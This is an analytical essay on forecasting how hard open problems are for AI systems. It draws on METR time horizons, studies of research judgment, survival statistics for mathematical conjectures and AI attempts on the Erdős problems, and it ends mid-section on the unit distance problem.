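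*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new task suite that METR published on November 20, 2026. The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

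### Whose hours?

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took several issues from METR's own code and compared how long maintainers and outside contractors spent on them. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. One issue involved adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and AI agents failed it in about 30 attempts. The contractors' times predicted the agents' results better, probably because the agents were also new to the code.

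Basing a human time estimate on the wrong kind of person can greatly change a forecast. With β at 0.86, a tenfold increase in human time lowers the chance of success from 50% to 12%.

How long a task takes people also depends on their tools. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. Human times measured with today's assistants may therefore be too short to compare with older measurements.

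Human task times are uncertain even for the same kind of person using the same tools. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the time horizons to account for this uncertainty. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human time is therefore much better suited to tracking AI progress than to forecasting a particular task.

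### Research tasks

RE-Bench, which METR includes in its suite, has seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research. In one, the solver uses small training runs to predict the best design for a much larger run. In another, the solver repairs a damaged language model. These tasks have no single correct answer, so people had eight hours to score as highly as possible. Kwa and colleagues rated all seven as eight-hour tasks and counted an AI attempt as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

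This is a sensible way to compare AI with human effort on open-ended work, but it makes human time useless for ranking the seven tasks, since all have the same rating. The threshold also depends on how skilled the participants were, and their access to AI tools may have raised their scores.

TheoPhysEval, from October 2026, has 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with checkable answers. According to its abstract, quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the problems correctly, for an average of under $3 each.

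METR's curve would have predicted a somewhat lower success rate of 80% on an eight-hour task, assuming a 40-hour horizon and the same β as before. The comparison is rough, because "a day or less" may often mean much less and β may have changed since 2025. But it suggests that AI success rates differ between fields even when the tasks take people equally long. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

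On everyday research work, AI seems to do worse than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which starts from a general index of AI ability rather than from attempts at METR's tasks. In a more direct test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

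Whether a computer can check the result may explain much of this contrast. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A forecaster would therefore want to know whether a computer can check a solution to each open problem, as well as how long the problem might take.

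### When nobody has finished the task

METR's human time ratings come from successful attempts. An open problem has no successful attempts, so its human time has to be guessed. METR also had to guess the times for 21 of the original tasks, and Cotra notes that guessed times are more common for longer tasks.

Estimates of how long tasks take people can change the results even when solutions exist. SWE-bench Verified includes engineers' estimates of how long each fix would take someone who already knew the code a little. When Kwa and colleagues used these estimates, the time horizon appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They found that contractors took longer than estimated, especially on the easiest tasks, so the estimates made the weaker models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

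Failed attempts also show how hard a task is. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, so the average successful time makes these tasks look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. Every attempt on an open problem has so far failed. If several specialists have each spent a month on one without success, a month is best treated as a rough lower limit on the time such a person would need.

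Even a good guess would fall outside the range where anyone has tested the curve. The longest task in the 2025 suite took about 30 hours, and some open problems have occupied people for years. Fithian's flat stretch shows that the relationship can change within the measured range, so there is little reason to trust it far beyond. (Mathematicians have nevertheless guessed such times for the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems.)

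Total human effort may also overstate difficulty for AI. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could do them at once. Some open problems may be more like a collection of separate short problems than they look. If Gowers is right that language models do well when a solution comes from trying many ordinary ideas, many copies of a model could take a few days to solve a problem that would take one person years. Extra copies would not make a problem easier if it needs a long chain of dependent steps.

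### Three different forecasts

Expert judgment can answer several questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher proposes a training method that should reduce language models' arithmetic mistakes.

| Forecast | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The idea will work | Testing the method and counting the mistakes |
| The proposal is good | Asking experienced researchers whether it is worth pursuing |
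| An AI will complete the task | Giving the project to an AI and checking its work |

Whether a proposal is good, whether its idea will work, and whether an AI can complete the task are separate questions. A proposal can be good even if the idea will probably fail, because success would be valuable or because researchers would learn from the failure. An AI can also run the experiment perfectly and find that the method does not help. Difficulty for AI concerns the third question, but most studies of research judgment have tested forecasts about one of the first two.

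### Will the idea work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can predict results without running the experiments. Each question gave a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two ideas for reaching it. The model had to say which idea did better on those benchmarks. Leading general-purpose models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing (50% accuracy), even with a tool for finding relevant papers. The paper attributes this to how the models were used rather than to a lack of ability. It also tested a system built for this task on unpublished projects, whose results no model could have read.

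A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trained small models on comparisons drawn from public leaderboards. The models matched or beat much larger general-purpose models. The data cover only language processing and may contain errors from the leaderboards. The paper also has too few experiments to show how much such a model would help researchers choose ideas.

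It is unclear how much this skill would help with open problems. In each comparison, somebody has already carried out both ideas and one did better, whereas every available idea for an open problem may fail. A model that always picked the better of two approaches could still be unable to predict whether either would produce a solution.

### Is the proposal good?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sets of proposals. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers reported strong confidence.

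The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77% by checking the labels against scores from researchers in the other discussion pair. Almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

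With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers it.

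The human figure of 77% also needs caution. It applies to pairs selected because researchers felt sure and saw a large difference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so one expert's quick opinion of a proposal is a weak predictor even of another expert's. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter doubted that the test provided enough resources for a considered opinion. Unlike the researchers, the models also had no chance to discuss a proposal and revise their scores.

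Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so neither percentage measures who was right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. Expert reviewers rated both without knowing which were which, and the AI proposals fell furthest below the human papers on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that they were weak rather than overlooked. But expected success is also the reviewers' forecast rather than a measured outcome.

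### How hard does it look?

People and models may also judge a problem's difficulty directly. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people from an online recruitment site to rate school competition problems for difficulty and interest, from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems. The models' average ratings correlated with the human averages on both scales. For interest, a model's averages explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages. When the human group was split randomly in half, one half's averages explained 71% of the variation in the other's, so some models matched the human ratings about as well as the two halves matched each other.

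The models did not reproduce how much people disagree. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one set of ratings would have to move to match the spread of another. For difficulty, this distance was about nine points between two groups of people and 13 to 29 points between people and models. Asking a model many times is therefore a poor substitute for asking many people.

Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting. The three most common reasons were an elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. Only the first can be judged before someone solves the problem. The study also compared opinions only with each other, so it does not show whether the problems that looked hard were the ones people or models failed to solve.

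### Will an AI complete the task?

Forecasts of AI success are easier to check, at least for overall ability. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Less than two months later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, Cotra called these forecasts much too conservative. The working week reported in November is about 40 hours, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so this figure is only loosely comparable with Cotra's forecasts.

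Cotra knows METR's work well and now works there, but she forecast how far AI would advance, not which tasks it would complete. Someone who had predicted GPT-5's time horizon exactly would still not have known which two-hour tasks the model would always solve or always fail.

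## How long a problem has been open

A forecaster can use age to rank open problems by difficulty only if old problems are less likely than new ones to be solved in the next few years. Historical data on conjectures give surprisingly little evidence that they are, although the data have gaps where age would matter most.

### How long conjectures have lasted

In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. It recorded when each one was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) used the list to estimate what share of conjectures are still open at each age.

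Averaging the times of the solved conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures stay open, because it leaves out those that have lasted longest. The Kaplan–Meier estimator accounts for this censoring by counting each open conjecture up to its present age. Suppose one conjecture was resolved after 20 years and another after 80, and two more are still open at ages 50 and 100. At age 20, one of the four is resolved, which leaves an estimated 75% open. The conjecture that is now 50 years old counts in that step but not in the next, so only two are left to observe at age 80. One of them is resolved at that age, which halves the estimate to 37.5%.

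For the real list, an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the estimates closely:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

This corresponds to a chance of about 0.6% a year that someone resolves a given conjecture. (The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, where the estimated share reaches zero.)

As with software flaws, the exponential curve means that a conjecture's chance of being resolved in a given year does not depend on its age. A conjecture from 1776 and one from 2016 would both have a 5.8% chance of being resolved in the next ten years. Taken at face value, the AI Impacts data imply that age is useless for choosing between notable conjectures.

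The data may be misleading. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were. Very recent solutions are probably also easier to remember, and some conjectures may have become notable because they were especially hard. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few data points.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved, and found signs that many others were missing from the list. They suspect that it leaves out most conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades, because a conjecture usually has to stay unsolved for a while before it becomes famous. If most new conjectures are solved quickly and never reach Wikipedia, the yearly chance of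 a solution starts high and drops with age, but the list doesn't show this drop.

Hisano and Sornette's own best fit was also exponential, but with a rate of 1% a year, or a half-life of 69 years. Three other families of curve fitted about as well, including some in which a problem's yearly chance of being solved changes with its age. They conclude that the true distribution can't be determined because the data are too sparse and the number of mathematicians has grown too much.

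Hisano and Sornette nevertheless used their rate to forecast P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist*, based on 18 solved problems, had given it about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. Critics objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out all the problems that are still open. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%. That is almost exactly the chance that a problem posed in 1971, as this one was, would be solved within 53 years at a rate of 1% a year. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so at a constant 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11%.

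### Why long survival can suggest difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that repeated failure makes a problem look harder, even when there is no data on other problems. He made this case in a 2014 Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and in an essay for the university's Future of Humanity Institute. The argument is about problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows even roughly how much work they will take.

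Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a threshold, an amount of work at which it gets solved and below which it does not. Someone who has no idea of the threshold's order of magnitude might spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude, so that 1 to 10 person-years is as likely as 10 to 100. If the plausible range runs from x to y, then

P(solved before effort z) = log(z/x)/log(y/x)

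Once people have spent effort z and failed, the threshold cannot be below z. The chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is then about

1/(z × ln(y/z))

If a problem is assumed to take between 1 and 10,000 person-years to solve, the next person-year of work has a 1.4% chance of success after 10 person-years of failure and a 0.2% chance after 100. The chance falls more slowly than failed effort accumulates, since ten times the effort cuts it by a factor of about seven.

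Cotton-Barratt makes the strong assumption that all resources are interchangeable, and notes that the formula also assumes the problem can be solved. The formula leaves out any evidence of how close a solution is. An expert may be sure that a problem will not be solved this year, or see that only one step is missing, and either judgment would outweigh an estimate based on total effort.

Toby Ord's analysis uses time instead of effort. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to last longer the longer they have already lasted, as with books that stay in print. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that in one strict version, where the median remaining life always equals the present age, something that has lasted t₀ years is still there at age t with probability

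S(t) = t₀/t

The formula gives an open problem a one-in-three chance of still being unsolved at three times its present age, and a one-in-four chance at four times. These forecasts are very different from those that assume a constant rate of solving.

| Age of the problem | Chance of a solution within ten years, at AI Impacts' rate | Chance of a solution within ten years, by the Lindy formula |
|---|---|---|
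| 5 years | 5.8% | 67% |
| 50 years | 5.8% | 17% |
| 250 years | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Ord shows that the Lindy effect does not require problems to get harder with age. Suppose every problem has its own constant yearly chance of being solved, and these chances vary widely. People tend to solve the easy problems first, so a problem that is still open after a century is probably one of the hard ones, even though its difficulty has not changed. If the chances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the share of problems still open eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the formula.

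The Lindy effect lasts only if some problems have a yearly chance of being solved that is arbitrarily close to zero. If even the hardest problem on a list has, say, a 0.5% chance every year, the effect fades once the easier ones have been solved, and a problem's age no longer helps predict how much longer it will stay open. This may be another reason why famous conjectures seem to be solved at a constant rate, because most of those that were easy for people had been solved before the list began.

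The astrophysicist Richard Gott derives the same formula by assuming complete ignorance about how long something will last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises Gott's rule for assigning too much probability to long futures. In 1993 the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, and the rule gave it a one-in-twenty chance of lasting more than another 2,337 years. Ord notes that the derivation depends on knowing only the thing's present age, and that other information will usually give a better estimate. A forecaster nearly always knows other things about an open problem, such as its field or who has worked on it.

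A problem's age can be a proxy for effort only if people have also worked on it steadily. If they worked on it for two years and then forgot it for 48, those 48 years give no evidence of how hard it is.

### Unanswered questions on Stack Exchange

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used age and popularity to look for hard questions for their benchmark, *UQ*. They collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most are about mathematics and computer science. One asks which polyhedron has the largest volume for a given total edge length.

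A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and rank in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also had to meet minimums that varied by site, from 200 to 2,000 views and from 5 to 75 net votes. Language models then screened out questions that were unclear or looked too easy, and people reviewed the rest.

| Stage | Questions left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
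| Unanswered questions on 80 sites | About 3,000,000 | |
| After rules on age, views, votes and format | 33,916 | 1.1% |
| After screening by language models | 7,685 | 22.7% |
| After human review | 500 | 6.5% |

The rules removed nearly 99% of the questions, but those that passed do not seem to have been especially hard. GPT-4o answered each one, and o4-mini estimated the chance that the answer was correct, which averaged 51%. It also estimated the chance that an expert could solve each question, which averaged 78%. The second stage lowered these averages to 14% and 32%, largely because it discarded questions with high estimates. Nie and colleagues found that models overrate answers, especially those of related models, so the 51% is probably too high. Still, it suggests that two years without an answer and a good number of votes are weak evidence of difficulty.

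Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unsolved because few people paid attention to them. They hoped that popular questions would be more likely to be truly hard. But viewing or voting on a question takes seconds, and a question can be popular because many people want to know the answer, even if few have tried to find it.

When the benchmark came out, at least one model's answer had passed an automated check on 144 of the 500 questions. People checked answers to 91 of these questions and accepted an answer to ten. In June 2026, the project's website, *About Unsolved Questions*, still listed ten questions as solved. It covered nine models, the newest from 2025. GPT-5's answers had passed the automated check on 88 questions, more than any other model's, but none counted as verified. The total therefore depends on how many answers people have checked as well as on what the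 models can do, and it doesn't measure the abilities of 2026 models.

UQ also cannot show whether age or votes predict failure, because the models did not attempt a comparison group of newer or less popular questions. The closest thing to a test is a subset of 25 questions with especially high engagement, for which people checked three answers and found all of them wrong. But at the overall acceptance rate of ten in 91, three answers would all be wrong about 70% of the time.

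### Old problems in the AI record

AI systems have helped to solve old problems. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to read nearly 33,000 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. Among papers that disclosed substantial use of AI, it found 717 records of named open problems, and the papers' authors described 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. Of the 329 records with a known problem date, 68 were of problems from before 1990. At least 50 of those 68 (74%) were described as resolved, which is close to the share for all 717 records.

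This does not show that age is irrelevant, because mathematicians who fail on an old problem seldom write a paper about it. The labels are also unreliable. The oldest entry on the list of resolved problems is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which was conjectured in 1913, but Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the recent paper presumably used AI to check or rewrite a known proof.

Benchmarks that count failures give a different impression, though they do not isolate age either. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, from the Goldbach conjecture of 1742 to a question first posted in 2025. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving an average of 14% of the problems as judged by four other models. Jenne and colleagues tested models on conjectures that were only months old. For about half of them, the models produced proofs or counterexamples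 that passed a model's review, at a median cost of less than two dollars per attempt.

Age may not explain this gap, because the two studies also chose their problems differently. Li and colleagues picked questions from the research literature and checked that each statement was faithful to its source. Jenne and colleagues drew theirs at random, including some with flawed statements. The studies also used different models as judges. A better test would compare old and new problems from the same collection that had received similar amounts of earlier work.

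### Years and effort

Such a test is difficult because nobody records how much work people have put into a problem, and the Erdős problems show that age can be a poor substitute. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that an "open" label on the Erdős website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched for a published solution and did not find one. Some of these problems may have been solved decades ago and forgotten, in which case even the time they are thought to have been open is wrong. Terence Tao has warned that others may never have had a serious attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom credit the website with reviving many of the forgotten problems that AI went on to solve. For those problems, it may make more sense to count the years since they appeared on the website than the years since they were posed.

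Effort can also grow over time. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures rose by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, their stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the effort on each problem also grew by 2% a year, and the Lindy formula holds for total effort instead of years, the chance of a solution in the next year is roughly that year's share of all the effort so far.

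| Age of the problem | Chance per year if effort is steady | Chance per year if effort grows by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 250 years | 0.4% | 2.0% |

If effort is steady over time, the older problem is one-fifth as likely to be solved, but if effort has grown, most of that difference disappears because few people were working during the extra 200 years. So failed effort can be good evidence of difficulty even when problems are solved at a nearly constant rate, as in the AI Impacts data. Effort per problem may have grown more slowly than this assumes, though, because more mathematicians also pose more problems to divide their time between.

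A forecast based on how long a problem has been open can change severalfold if it counts researchers' work or computing power instead of calendar years. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence by 2036, using little more than the fact that decades of research had not yet produced it. The central estimate was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computing power, though the 15% estimate also gave some weight to a later starting date. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing quickly, so the next 15 years would contain a much larger share of the total effort than of the total time.

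### When the solver changes

AI Impacts last updated its data on conjectures in 2020, so its rate of 0.6% a year describes human mathematicians. It also groups conjectures only by age, so its data on 20-year-old conjectures may come from 1800 or 2010. A new kind of solver becomes available for problems of every age at the same time, which a curve based only on age cannot represent.

Cotton-Barratt's model is similarly limited because it gives each problem a single threshold. If people have spent 100 person-years on a problem without solving it, its threshold for people is above 100 person-years. How much this implies about an AI system depends on how similar the system's methods are to people's, as with earlier searches for software flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 1, which had been open since 1931.

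When a new solver arrives, both the historical solve rate and the solver's initial success rate can produce bad forecasts. Imagine 1,000 open problems that people have been solving at 0.6% a year, or six a year. A new AI system then tries all of them and solves 100, far more than the historical rate would have predicted. Applying the new rate of about 10% to the remaining 900 would predict another 90 solutions the following year. That could be far too high, because the system has already solved most of the problems it can, and running it again may add few. The next large batch might come only with a better model or a much bigger budget.

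A forecaster can probably learn more from how many recent AI systems have failed on a problem than from how many years it has been open. The forecaster also needs to know how much each attempt cost. The number of failures is available only where someone has tried AI systems on a whole list of problems and published the failures.

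## Systematic AI attempts on the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers, many of them in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He also posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. For answers to some of them he offered prizes, from $10 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard or important he thought the question was.

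Erdős's questions were scattered across many sources until 2023, when Thomas Bloom started a list for his own use because he could not keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. The list grew into erdosproblems.com, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes. At the end of October 2025, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. By August 2026 it had 1,217, 652 of them open.

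The collection is useful for studying difficulty because it contains many problems that vary greatly in how hard they are. Each problem has a page that records where Erdős raised it and what progress people have made, so a forecaster can look up its history before an AI system tries it.

Between January 2024 and August 2025, when AI had contributed little, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved. That is about 67 a year from a list of at most about 700 open problems, or roughly 10% a year. The rate for the famous conjectures in AI Impacts' data is 0.6% a year. For some of the 111, people had only rediscovered an older proof. Even so, many of the problems evidently needed little more than someone to look at them.

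### The long tail

Terence Tao, who keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, says that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. They range from a core of very hard problems that many people have worked on to a long tail that hardly anyone has studied. Many problems in the tail are easy enough for current AI tools. Tao finds it difficult to tell in advance which problems are easy, but says a problem is more likely to be easy if Erdős stated it only once and the literature contains little follow-up work.

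This cue can fairly be used to predict difficulty before a solution is known, and it should work better than age because it partly reflects effort. However, people may have tried a problem and published nothing because they got nowhere. A problem may also lack follow-up because its statement is unclear, or because somebody solved it long ago in a paper that uses different terms. Researchers could test the cue by counting the references for every problem in a large batch that an AI system had attempted, including those it failed to solve. They would need each problem's page as it stood before the attempt, since a solution leads to new references.

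Erdős's prizes are another candidate, because they are expert ratings made before any solution was known. But he offered no prize for many of the problems, and the amounts reflected importance as well as difficulty, so a large prize does not always mean he thought a problem was very hard.

### What the public record leaves out

Tao's list records successes, but a forecaster also needs to know about the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described the results so far as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Companies have little reason to announce that their model made no progress on a problem, and such announcements are unlikely to spread far on social media.

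In his later essay on mathematics and AI, Tao also complains that people often fail to disclose how much human help the model had and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Each omission makes problems look easier for AI than they are. For example, a forecaster who doesn't know that a mathematician suggested the main idea might wrongly expect the model to do as well alone. Adamczewski and Bloom add that people seldom run different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to solve them.

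Until May 2026, most new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available chatbots. This surprised Bloom, given how much attention AI companies were paying to the site. Two of the most successful were Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college. In December 2025 they began giving models problems in batches. Price would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy check it, and repeat until something looked workable. This is a sensible way to find solutions, but it leaves no record of failures unless someone keeps a log.

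Some successes are uncertain too. According to Tao's essay, the Erdős site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Some submitters have said they are not qualified to judge the proofs themselves. Some problems counted as failures may therefore already have a correct but unconfirmed solution.

### Sweeps that counted the failures

A few projects have disclosed how many problems they tried. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind run on 700 problems that the site listed as open. From December 2 to 9, 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. An automated check reduced the 700 answers to 212 candidates, which human reviewers cut to 27 and then to 13. Of the 200 candidates that people graded, 137 had serious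 flaws.

Most of the 13 solutions were not new. The researchers at first counted six as new solutions that the system had found by itself. In February 2026 they cut this to five, because the solution to problem 935 was already known. A later Quanta Magazine article reports four new solutions and nine that were already in print. By that count, Aletheia's rate of new solutions was about 0.6% (four of 700), compared with 1.9% for all 13.

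*From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues that 13 in 700 is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that the system found in old papers, and the 700 include problems that were listed as open only because nobody had updated the website.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these 13 problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". That is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't cover the other 687, many of which may be just as obscure. If so, obscurity would be a poor guide to which problems the system could solve.

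*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website set up by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, records failed attempts as well as successful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro made most of the attempts. In a post on January 17, 2026, Tao (2026) estimated the true success rate on the Erdős problems at one or two percent, with most successes among the easiest. He saw no sign that a typical Erdős problem was within reach. The estimate depends on people reviewing the answers, since the site's "solved" label means only that a model claimed a solution.

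*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reported a run that avoided most of the grading. In the system, AlphaProof Nexus, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) drafts a proof in Lean with gaps in it, and Lean reports any errors. The model then revises the draft and tries to fill the gaps, calling AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system trained to prove theorems, if necessary. Several copies work in parallel and build on one another's most promising drafts. The researchers gave the system all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean and stopped each search after 3,000 rounds.

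It proved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine belong to only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Two are still open because the system settled only some of the parts or a variant, and whether the last is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

| System | Date | Problems tried | Success rate |
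|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | December 2025 | 700 | 1.9%, or 0.6% counting only new solutions |
| Mostly GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Problems in a public database | 1% to 2% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Published May 2026 | 353 Lean statements | 2.5% |

These rates do not show how fast AI improved over those months, because the systems had different budgets and different tasks. AlphaProof Nexus had to write every step in Lean, which is harder than writing prose, and others had solved some of the easiest problems on the site before it ran. But its list also included weaker variants of some problems. All three rates predate OpenAI's October release on about 4,000 open problems.

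A forecaster who could identify the nine solved statements in advance would have saved a lot of money. The successful searches cost a few hundred dollars each, but Tsoukalas and colleagues note that this figure excludes the cost of finding which problems the system could solve. Even if each failure cost no more than a success, the total cost per solved statement would be about 39 times that of a successful search (353 divided by nine).

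Tsoukalas and colleagues also reran the nine solved statements with simpler systems. A basic version, in which copies of the same model worked separately with only Lean's error messages to guide them, solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Versions with smaller models solved none. For these statements, the choice of model mattered more than the elaborate software around it. But the researchers reran only the nine successes, so they would have missed any statements that the basic version could solve and the full system could not.

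### Problems 333 and 728

On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto said this was the second time he had made such a mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

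Ten days later, the pair had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem concerns factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). It asks how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. If a + b equals n, the division is always exact. Without limits on a and b, the excess can be huge for trivial reasons, so the site's users had to work out which limits Erdős had in mind. They settled on keeping both numbers below some fixed fraction of n.

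GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that, for any chosen multiple of log n, the excess can be about that large for infinitely many n. In his post on the result, Tao called the solution more or less autonomous, rather than fully so, because the model had received some feedback after its first attempt.

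The result was new, but its method was close to existing work. As Sothanaphan explains, Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar strategies on related questions, and Pomerance soon extended his earlier paper to get similar results. Modified versions of the argument also solved problems 729 and 401. Since variations of one argument can solve several Erdős problems, three solved problems may be closer to one piece of evidence about difficulty than to three.

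Before anyone searched the literature thoroughly, problems 333 and 728 looked much alike, because the site listed both as open and an AI system produced a proof of each within the same two weeks. A forecaster interested in new results would count only 728 as a success. One interested in what a model can prove might also count 333, provided that the model derived the proof rather than reproducing it from its training data, which is hard to establish. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces a published argument without citing it.

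*From Solvers to Research* counts about 60 contributions to Erdős problems that AI systems made without significant human help and for which nobody has found comparable published work. For about 25 others, people found comparable earlier work only afterwards. So roughly three in ten of the contributions that first seemed new were not, and that share could rise as people keep searching.

Searching old papers has been one of AI's main contributions. In the autumn of 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem listed as open and got a reference to a published solution. Scientific American reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke then found lost solutions to nine more. In the months that followed, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

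Lost solutions also bias the comparison between neglected and well-known problems. Experts would know if somebody had solved a famous problem, but a solution to an obscure one can go unnoticed for decades. If a count of AI solutions includes answers that the system found in the literature or remembered, neglected problems will therefore look easier for AI than they are.

### The unit distance problem

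By the spring of 2026, it looked as if AI systems could solve only Erdős problems that people had neglected. The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, broke that pattern. With n points in a row, n − 1 pairs are exactly one unit apart, while a square grid gives about 2n such pairs. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got slightly more:

n^(1 + C/log log n)

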